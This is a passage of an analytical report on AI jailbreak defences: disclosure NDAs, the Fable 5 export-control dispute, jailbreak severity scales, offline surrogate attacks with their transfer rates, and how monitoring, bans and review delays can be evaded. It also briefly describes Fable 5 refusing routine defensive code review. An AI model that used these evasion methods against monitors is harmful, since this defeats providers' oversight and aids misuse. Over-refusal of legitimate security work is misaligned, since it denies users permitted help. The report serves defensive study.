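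Google says that fixing problems like jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* supports this claim for the six attacks it tested. But a provider also has to avoid new false alarms on live traffic, which may well take longer than blocking the attacks.

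They also object to the terms of the NDAs. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who signs may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model, so other companies may remain exposed after one has patched it. The companies also judge for themselves how serious each report is, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a universal jailbreak would embarrass them. Legal scholars have suggested that companies have another reason to stay silent, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them.

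Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies and would have an obvious place in the larger system they propose. Their description of the available reporting routes is also slightly too bleak for Anthropic, which accepts jailbreak reports by email. But the contract terms come from the companies themselves and don't depend on anyone's impressions.

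For the short term, they want NDAs to keep covering harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. They also ask for published grading criteria, year-round programs and regular sharing of jailbreaks between companies. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive each report, grade it, notify every affected company at once and publish how long fixes took. Ordinary software has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though it will achieve little unless AI companies respond to the reports.

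### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A report can reach a government before a company has agreed that anything needs fixing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

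The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Techzine, Fable 5 had refused to do a security review of code with known flaws, but cooperated when asked to fix the code instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model identified several flaws this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this the *safety margin*, and argued that the Amazon technique bypassed only blocks within this margin, where the work is routine and defensive. In its tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the one exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

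Officials described a far more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak posed no serious risk and refused to fix it. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

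A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in its first call the government gave no details and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

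Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, says she is the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. She concluded that the researchers had done ordinary defensive work and that no jailbreak had occurred. More than a hundred security specialists joined her in asking the government to lift the controls. Her experience gives her opinion weight, although Anthropic had asked her to review the report (Fortune, 2026).

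Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question. It named the models that could do the same work, whereas the officials gave no example of an ability that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders can't repeat it without the report. The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to judge because the two sides gave incompatible accounts of private calls.

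To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by the Miami Herald, said that officials had worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block the same request in a new disguise.

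The patch also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding. That was hard to avoid, because programmers often ask for help with faulty code, and a classifier can't easily separate their requests from an attacker's. A provider may be able to reduce these false positives later. Anthropic has since updated Fable 5's separate biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless questions than it did at launch.

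### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to a provisional level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
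- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the provisional level, for example when a patch will take a long time, but can't lower it.

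The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, followed with version 1.0 of its own scale for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four very similar scores, each from zero to three. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Techzine had doubted that Anthropic's draft would be widely adopted, partly because OpenAI wasn't among the companies working on it. OpenAI's membership gives the Forum's version a better chance.

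Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how much capability the Fable 5 bypass added. If other models could do the same work, as Anthropic said, the gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, as the officials said, the gain was close to the maximum. Either scale would have focused the argument on measuring that gain, which is better than arguing about the word "jailbreak", but neither would have decided who should measure it or whether the other side had to accept the result.

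The scores for ease of discovery differ more than the rest:

| Score | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The jailbreak takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Finding it takes a great deal of money for queries, privileged access or specialized computing |
| Highest | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up and use it |

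The Forum's version is closer to what query monitoring can influence. A provider that bans accounts quickly makes a search harder, which should lower the score of any jailbreak that only a long search can find. Quick bans would not change the score of a simple rewording like the one in the Amazon report, which someone might find in a handful of attempts.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking would be hard to score. It took months to develop, which points to the lowest score on Anthropic's scale, but its queries cost only a few hundred dollars. Under the Forum's definition, the score might depend on whether the researchers' exemption from bans counts as privileged access.

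Anthropic's allowance for confidentiality is also questionable. A secret jailbreak is less dangerous than a public one, but other people may find it independently, and the reporter's silence doesn't make that harder. A company could also lower its own product's severity score by binding researchers with an NDA.

An earlier formula leaves out discovery altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

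score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 R + 0.3 F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and F the average quality of the harmful answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. It would score the same whether one researcher knew about it or thousands of people had copied it from a forum. On the two newer scales, its discovery score would rise as soon as somebody posted it, so a company that had put off a patch because of a low score would have to reconsider.

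## Attacks prepared offline on a surrogate model

Query monitoring can't detect an attack that someone prepares entirely on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues call this a *zero-query attack* because the attacker never queries the target while preparing the attack. A longer query history or a better similarity measure wouldn't help, since the failed attempts stay on a computer the attacker owns or rents and never reach the provider.

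These attacks are possible because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, even if they were trained on different data. The earliest black-box attacks on image classifiers relied on this. Attackers trained a substitute classifier, used its gradient to make an adversarial example, and sent that example to the target classifier.

### Training the target against transferred attacks

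Chen and colleagues paired their detector with *ensemble adversarial training*, an existing method, to make zero-query attacks less likely to work. The provider collects several models with different designs, makes adversarial examples against each, and trains its own classifier to label those pictures correctly. A classifier that withstands attacks built on several unrelated models should also be harder to fool with an attack built on the attacker's own model.

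They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a surrogate that had not been used in the training. To favor the attacker, they trained the surrogate on the same images as the target. The one-step attack in the table follows the surrogate's gradient once, while the Carlini–Wagner attack makes many small adjustments.

| Pictures sent to the target | Mislabeled by an ordinary classifier | Mislabeled after ensemble adversarial training |
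|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| One-step attack, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, one chosen wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

After the training, the first two attacks did little or no better than sending unaltered pictures. But the classifier now got about one in seven unaltered pictures wrong, nearly double its previous error rate for honest customers.

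The detector still worked in front of the trained classifier. The best version of NES succeeded in 17% of trials and triggered 442 detections per success, compared with 76% and 97 without the training. The Boundary attack still succeeded 95% of the time, with 391 detections. The training defends against transferred attacks but barely weakens the Boundary attack, the stronger of the two query searches.

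Chen and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on labels obtained from the target. It succeeded 14% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 5% against the trained one, with 82 detections in both cases. Building the surrogate took 8,192 queries, which made the attack quite detectable. Someone attacking a language model can usually download an open model instead of building a surrogate.

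### How many trials remain visible

Besides being stealthier, working on a surrogate lets the attacker read the model's internals, which GCG requires, and avoid query fees and rate limits. The stealth is incomplete, though, because the attacker has to send a prompt to the target to learn whether it transfers.

Suppose each prompt built on the surrogate has a probability *p* of working on the target, independently of the others. The chance that the first success comes on trial *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and the average number of trials is

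expected visible queries = 1 / p

If *p* is 2%, the attacker sends 50 queries on average, and 49 of them fail. The chance of at least one success within *n* queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the last column below.

| Chance that a prompt transfers | Average visible queries | Average failures | Queries for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 2% | 50 | 49 | 149 |
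| 0.2% | 500 | 499 | 1,497 |

If the provider flags every failed attempt and bans an account after 100 flags, an attacker whose prompts transfer 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of losing an account before the first success. A provider that uses the share of queries flagged instead of the count could react much sooner.

A universal jailbreak takes more trials because the attacker has to test each candidate on several requests. If 2% of candidates are universal and the attacker tries each on eight requests, the average rises to 400 visible queries. Nearly all of them would be flagged, which would use up about four accounts. Four hundred queries is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but a provider could still detect that many.

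### When the trials are not independent

When p is the average transfer rate, 1/p often underestimates the number of trials an attacker needs. Suppose that half of all harmful requests have a transfer rate of 3.9% and the other half 0.1%. The average rate is 2%, so 1/p is 50 trials. But the easier requests take about 26 trials each and the harder ones 1,000, for an average of 513.

*GCG* produces suffixes, strings of text that the attacker adds to the end of a request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a suffix transfers less well for requests that more strongly activate a model's internal pattern of refusal. Transfer rates are therefore likely to be lowest for the requests a provider has trained its model hardest to refuse.

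The best evidence that repeated tries are not independent comes from a control experiment in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). Luo and Han repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to several models without a jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 5 of the requests within five tries and 9 within 80. If every try had the same independent chance of success, it would have complied with about 56 within 80 tries. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 7 to 11, compared with an expected 69. These models evidently refuse most harmful requests however often someone repeats them.

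Resending the same jailbreak helps little for a similar reason. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) tested attempts to talk models into wrong sums and found that an attack that succeeded once usually succeeded again when the model generated a new answer. An attacker therefore needs different candidates, but those built on one surrogate tend to exploit the same weaknesses. If the target doesn't share them, most of the candidates will fail together.

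The provider's response can also lower *p* during the trials. Luo and Han point out that Anthropic may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so the fiftieth prompt from an account may face a stronger defense than the first.

After 50 failures, the attacker also can't tell whether to continue. Fifty straight failures have a 36% chance of occurring if *p* is 2%, and they are certain if *p* is zero, in which case the offline preparation was wasted even though the defender couldn't see it.

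### Transfer to closed language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, reported that attacks prepared on small open models worked on up to 87.9% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. One of the surrogates, Vicuna, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made it an unusually good stand-in for OpenAI's models.

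Attacks of this kind have since become much less effective against closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved on GCG, and a suffix developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Luo and Han allowed 15 queries per request and found that GCG succeeded on 15 of 100 requests to GPT-4o, compared with 7 without a suffix, and on 2 of 100 to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 5 without one.

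Other kinds of attack transfer better. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used seven methods, including its own, AGR, to prepare prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *JailBound* (2026) used a somewhat larger Qwen model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and sent them unchanged to closed models. The last column of the table gives 1/p, assuming independence.

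| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Transfer rate | Average visible trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% | 50 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 18.7% | 5.3 |
| AGR | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% | 1.6 |
| AGR | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 1.4 |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% | 3.0 |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 5.7 |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 70.0% | 1.4 |
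| *ContextualJailbreak* | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 5.7 |

At a transfer rate of 70%, the attacker would hardly need to search, and a monitor that looks for repeated attempts would have almost nothing to detect. The row for PAIR shows that a method designed to query the target can also run on a surrogate, where the defender can't see its failed attempts.

The highest rates need some caution. *ContextualJailbreak* used gpt-oss-120B as both surrogate and judge, so it had selected attacks whose results that judge rated as fully harmful. It counted a transfer as successful if the reply scored at least 4 out of 5, but only 17.5% of the attacks got a 5 on GPT-5, and 7.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. Its 50 test requests ranged from hacking to harassment, and only ten concerned chemical or biological harm, where providers concentrate their strongest safeguards. Luo and Han, who used other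 attacks, left the newest closed models out of their main experiments because success rates in pilot runs were close to zero.

Some requests also succeed without any attack. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image built on a 7-billion-parameter surrogate had a 26% success rate on GPT-5, compared with 24% with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image lowered the success rate from 30% to 20%. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the same study reports the success rate without an attack.

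### What makes a surrogate close to its target

Several results suggest that attacks transfer best between related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied a similar problem, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

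*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed image-accepting models with open ones. In two of the pairs, both models came from the same developer. Attacks transferred better within the paper's pairs than between models paired at random.

Transfer also depends on whether the surrogate is stronger or weaker than the target. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on three smaller open models 46% to 72% of the time. Attacks found on the smaller models worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2% to 24% of the time, and the highest rate came from gpt-oss-20B, which is in the same model family. Transfer from weaker to stronger models matters because an attacker usually has little reason to attack a target no more capable than the surrogate, which could answer the harmful request itself.

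Too much optimization can make transfer worse. *JailBound* compared two sets of prompts and found that the set tuned more aggressively to the surrogate had lower transfer rates (13.7% versus 21.3% on Claude Opus 4.5). The researchers suspect that these prompts overfit, exploiting quirks of the surrogate that other models didn't have. An attacker can do extra offline work without being seen, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of visible trials.

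### Transfer to safeguard classifiers

A jailbreak for a well-defended service has to get past the safeguard classifiers as well as the model. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could prepare such a jailbreak offline. The researchers, from FAR.AI and AISI, built their own target by placing an open model, Qwen3-14B, between two classifiers based on Google's Gemma 2, one to check prompts and one to check replies. The best of three existing attacks failed on every request in a set of clearly harmful ones.

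They then attacked this target in two ways:

| | Developed by querying the target | Developed on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 71% | 33% |
| Queries to the target during development | at least 800,000, by a count from the published settings | none for the optimization itself |
| Further queries per harmful request | up to 40 | up to 40 |
| Computing time for development | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |

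The surrogate was a similar set of classifiers based on Qwen3, with much simpler instructions. An attacker who used all 40 queries on every request would send about 120 queries per success. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a provider's monitoring would be less likely to catch the offline attack, which seems right given the difference in query volume.

But the figure of 40 understates what an outsider would need. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising results by testing them on the target's individual components. A customer of a closed service can't do that and would have to try combinations on the whole system, which adds queries the service can see. The researchers also expect the offline attack to fail against a classifier that reads a reply while the model is still writing it. However, their classifiers blocked 15% of harmless prompts, so a real service with a lower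 false positive rate might be easier to attack.

The evidence so far favors the defenders of deployed classifiers. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transfer attack that had found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against either system they tested, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or GPT-5's input classifier. This evidence is limited, because they add that most comparable automated attacks don't target classifiers. Someone who succeeded might also not have disclosed it.

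Providers can make surrogates less useful. McKenzie and colleagues advise against releasing a safeguard classifier or a close relative of it, either as an open model or as a separate moderation service. They also recommend training classifiers on private data or building them from an unpublished model. If this lowers the transfer rate from 20% to 2%, an attacker needs on average 50 attempts that the provider can see instead of five, which gives query monitoring many more chances to detect the attack.

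### When stealth decides the choice

If a direct search takes Q queries, preparing the attack offline reduces the number the provider sees whenever

p > 1 / Q

PAIR sent GPT-4 about 121 queries per success, counting failed requests, so preparing attacks on a surrogate would reduce the number of queries to GPT-4 if more than 0.8% of them transferred. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, so there a transfer rate above one in 660,000 would be enough. Using a surrogate could therefore save an attacker the most queries against the best-defended systems, but nobody has publicly shown that transfer works against them.

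The value of that saving depends on the provider's rules. Suppose the provider flags half of PAIR's 121 queries, and a surrogate with a 10% transfer rate reduces the flags from 60 to 9. If the provider bans accounts after 100 flags and a new account costs $5, each flag costs the attacker five cents, and the surrogate saves about $2.55. If the provider bans accounts after ten flags and a new account costs $50, the surrogate saves $255. An attacker who can't replace a banned account would have a 65% chance of success before the tenth flag, but only 18% if the transfer rate were 2%.

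Avoiding detection is a strong reason to work offline when bans are strict, accounts are expensive and the attacker has a surrogate close to the target. In *ContextualJailbreak*, a direct search of gpt-oss-120B got a substantially harmful answer to 40% of requests within ten attempts and to 90% within 100. A provider that stopped attackers after ten attempts would prevent more than half of the successes found within 100, but an attacker with a close surrogate could make the other 90 attempts on the surrogate, where the provider would not see them.

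Jailbreaking a weakly defended model takes few queries, so preparing the attack offline hides little. The same search succeeded within ten attempts on every request to Qwen3-8B and on 96% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B. In Luo and Han's tests, a jailbreak that disguises the request with ready-made templates needed no surrogate and succeeded on 98 of 100 requests to GPT-4o within 36 queries each. The best transferred attack succeeded on 16, although it had only 15 queries per request. An attacker would do better to query such a target directly, since a few dozen queries would seldom lead to a ban.

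Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. One transferred attack succeeded on 44 of 100 requests within 15 queries each, while a direct search with Tree of Attacks succeeded on 17 within 80 queries each. Here the surrogate helped mainly by producing a more effective attack, and secondarily by reducing the number of visible queries.

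## Whether monitoring and bans can make up for a model that can be jailbroken

Davies's team has broken every model it has tried, so a provider has to expect some attackers to get past its safeguards. Greenblatt (2024) argued that a provider could still prevent catastrophes if people can use the model only through its servers. His post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, began as a comment on O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), which called for more work on *adversarial robustness*, a model's ability to behave properly when somebody designs inputs to make it fail.

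### Why catching a few requests might be enough

Greenblatt's main example is a small group without top expertise that wants to make a biological weapon. He assumes they would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of requests. The provider would have hundreds of chances to notice them, and noticing them once might be enough if the provider then banned them and called the police.

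If a monitor catches each harmful request with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of *n* requests is

P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If *d* is 5%, the monitor misses any one request 95% of the time. The probability that it misses 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so it catches at least one of them about 95% of the time.

| Harmful requests | Monitor catches 1% of requests | 5% | 20% |
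|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Greenblatt calculates that an attacker who makes 100 requests, each with a 5% chance of being detected, has a 99.4% chance of being caught. He concedes that if more than 200 people tried, one might get lucky. By the same formula, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 attackers would escape detection. He therefore proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into such attempts, the provider must either shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable.

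His plan starts by removing biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to people who need one. Customers would have to show something like a passport, which would make second accounts harder to open and prosecution easier. They would also pay perhaps five times the normal price, partly to cover the cost of monitoring. Several monitors would check the traffic, some given only the prompt, some only the reply, and some a paraphrase. Biology experts would review the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total. The provider would permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak and report anyone who seemed to be planning an attack.

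Greenblatt considers cybercrime easier to manage, because AI would mainly make an existing business cheaper and the damage would build up over many requests. He estimates that a provider might only need to hold harmful requests below 100,000 to keep the damage below $100 million. But he admits that a provider may be unable to demand passports from everyone who uses its main product.

The premise that a biological attack takes many requests still rests mostly on expert judgment. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) predicts that non-experts would need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months to develop a weapon of mass destruction. That supports the premise, but dozens are far fewer than Greenblatt's hundreds. With 30 requests, a monitor would have to catch nearly 10% of them, instead of 5%, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

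### What human review would cost

O'Gara estimated the cost of having people read every query. He assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20 a month, sends 300 queries a month and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each. That comes to 75 minutes per subscriber per month, which would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour. For a service the size of Google Search, with about 3 trillion queries a year, he estimated that review at one cent per query would cost $30 billion a year, roughly two thirds of his estimate of the search business's profits.

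Greenblatt proposes that people review only the 0.01% to 1% of queries that the monitors rate most suspicious. Reviewing 1% would cut O'Gara's figure of $18.75 per subscriber per month to 19 cents. But that figure assumes that reviewers cost $15 an hour and spend 15 seconds on each query, and a biology expert costs more and needs longer to judge a technical exchange. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs five minutes per query, reviewing 1% of queries costs $25 per subscriber per month, and reviewing 0.1% costs $2.50. A specialist service with higher prices could afford this more easily than a mass-market chatbot.

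The reviewers would also see very few real attacks. Suppose the biology model receives a million legitimate queries and 100 from one attacker. A monitor with a 5% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would send the reviewers about five harmful queries and 1,000 harmless ones. If tired reviewers recognized only half of the harmful ones, the effective detection rate would be 2.5%, and the chance of catching someone who sends 60 requests would fall from 95% to 78%.

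### Whether the monitors need to be robust

O'Gara replied that the monitors are AI systems too, so attackers can fool them. A provider could do without robust monitors only if its staff read every query. Attacks on detection systems often succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, and he argued that a provider that used such unreliable systems to save much on reviewers would miss more attacks.

Greenblatt answered that the monitors can work even if they miss most harmful requests. He also suspected that the researchers behind those success rates could try repeatedly and hadn't faced a varied set of monitors. In his plan, attackers wouldn't learn that a monitor had caught them until the provider banned them, so they couldn't use its verdicts to improve their prompts.

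O'Gara accepted this about the paper he had cited, but said that other attacks had done about as well against models like Claude, which had several defenses. As far as he knew, Anthropic didn't ban people for attempted misuse at the time, so nobody had tested bans, but he thought they would probably help a lot. He also thought Claude 2 could probably meet Greenblatt's targets of 5% detection and 0.1% false positives. He still worried that later attacks, especially ones using images, might get past monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt suggested giving some monitors only the text of the reply, without any images.

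A monitor with a 95% bypass rate could still catch people who send many requests, and Greenblatt's calculation already assumes that rate. Even at a 99% bypass rate, the monitor would have a 95% chance of catching someone who sent 300 requests, if its mistakes were independent. Whether they are independent matters much more than the bypass rate.

### When one prompt fools the monitor every time

A prompt that evades a monitor once may evade it every time. In that case, the attacker can use it to send hundreds of requests without giving the provider another chance to catch them. The table compares three monitors that each catch 5% of all harmful requests.

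| How the monitor's catches are distributed | Average chance of catching someone who sends 60 requests |
|---|---|
| It catches 5% of every attacker's requests | 95% |
| It catches 10% of requests from half the attackers and none from the other half | 50% |
| It catches every request from one attacker in 20 and none from the rest | 5% |

A provider that measures only the overall detection rate can't tell these cases apart. Greenblatt proposes a more informative test, in which a team of biology and language-model experts attempts a moderate number of varied harmful requests, such as 50. He would trust the system only if it was very likely to catch the team before it finished.

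The large human test of Anthropic's earlier classifiers partly supports independence. Of the 339 participants who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Even after seven answers, the last question took them at least three hours of active work. A real attacker who had to adapt a jailbreak this much for each question would give a monitor many new chances to detect the attack.

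The universal jailbreaks found by Boundary Point Jailbreaking suggest the opposite, but that search depended on learning whether the classifier had blocked each query. A monitor that gives no signal until the provider bans the user doesn't reveal this, so the same search wouldn't work against it. An attacker could still develop a jailbreak on a surrogate and hope that it also gets past the hidden monitors. Greenblatt's test would allow the experts to try this.

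### What happens after a monitor catches someone

Catching one request stops an attack only if the attacker can't continue elsewhere. If someone sends ten requests from each of six accounts, a monitor that detects 5% of such requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the provider can't link the accounts, it bans only the accounts it caught, and the attacker can keep using the others. At the same detection rate, someone who divides 60 requests equally among three companies has a 36% chance of going unnoticed at any given company.

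Greenblatt's answer is to involve the police, who can stop a person whatever accounts they use. Companies haven't always contacted them. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any of the incidents to the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law doesn't generally require companies to report such requests. OpenAI says it reports users when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. The Journal also found similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

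OpenAI now seems to report people to law enforcement more often. It claims to have made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). An earlier Journal report, summarized in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the 200 involved biological weapons.

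If the police don't get involved, a ban mainly costs the attacker time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this into a method for estimating risk. They consider an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would make Q requests a day if there were no safeguards. If E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered, then

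p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p_with(t) and p_without(t) are the chances of success after time *t* with and without safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer.

For example, sending 60 requests at three a day takes 20 days. A monitor that catches 5% of them leads to three bans on average. If the attacker needs ten days to get each new verified account, the project takes 50 days instead of 20. An attacker willing to spend only a month would fail.

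Clymer and colleagues then estimate the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. To measure the delay from bans, they would have one team look for jailbreaks without actually losing accounts, and another try to get around the identity checks. They would then add the second team's time to the first team's results for each ban that would have occurred.

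This is more realistic than assuming that being caught once ends the project, but Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also describes amateurs, whereas a government could probably supply as many identities as its agents needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that one company alone would likely find it difficult or impossible to make models highly robust against misuse by states.

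### Blocking an answer and discovering it later

If monitoring detects a jailbreak only after the attacker has received the answer, the provider can punish the person or interrupt the project, but it can't take the answer back. In the cases the Journal described, some users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Suspending the users' accounts did not take back those instructions, although it is disputed whether such answers add much to what people can already find elsewhere.

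Anthropic uses both real-time classifiers, which can block an answer, and offline monitors. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the offline monitors perform better but can't intervene right away. In OpenAI's biology safeguards, a monitor that finds an exchange unsafe blocks the response and also triggers an automated review, with human reviewers when needed, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

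Blocking alone leaves the attacker free to try again. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models declined 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test. OpenAI acknowledged that the test didn't account for people who try new prompts after a block, and said it would keep using human monitoring. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 77 attempts to get one answer. Most attackers would eventually succeed if they could keep trying, but the blocked attempts, 76 on average, would give the provider a strong reason to ban them first.

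The two approaches also conflict. Blocking an answer keeps it from the attacker but reveals that the prompt failed. Silent monitoring avoids revealing this, but the attacker gets the answer. A provider can block the most dangerous answers and silently monitor exchanges where one answer matters less.

For silent monitoring to interrupt a project, the provider has to act quickly. Suppose an attacker sends *m* requests a day and the provider takes L days to review a flag and ban the account. The monitor then has to catch one of roughly the first n − mL requests, so the chance of stopping the attacker before the last answer is about

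1 − (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵐᴸ

If an attacker sends 60 requests at three a day and each has a 5% chance of being detected, a week's delay in review reduces the chance of banning the attacker before they finish from 95% to about 86%, and a two-week delay reduces it to about 60%. An attacker who sends all 60 requests in one day would finish before even a two-day review was complete. Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts while reviewers examine their flagged queries, which would prevent this but also interrupt honest customers.

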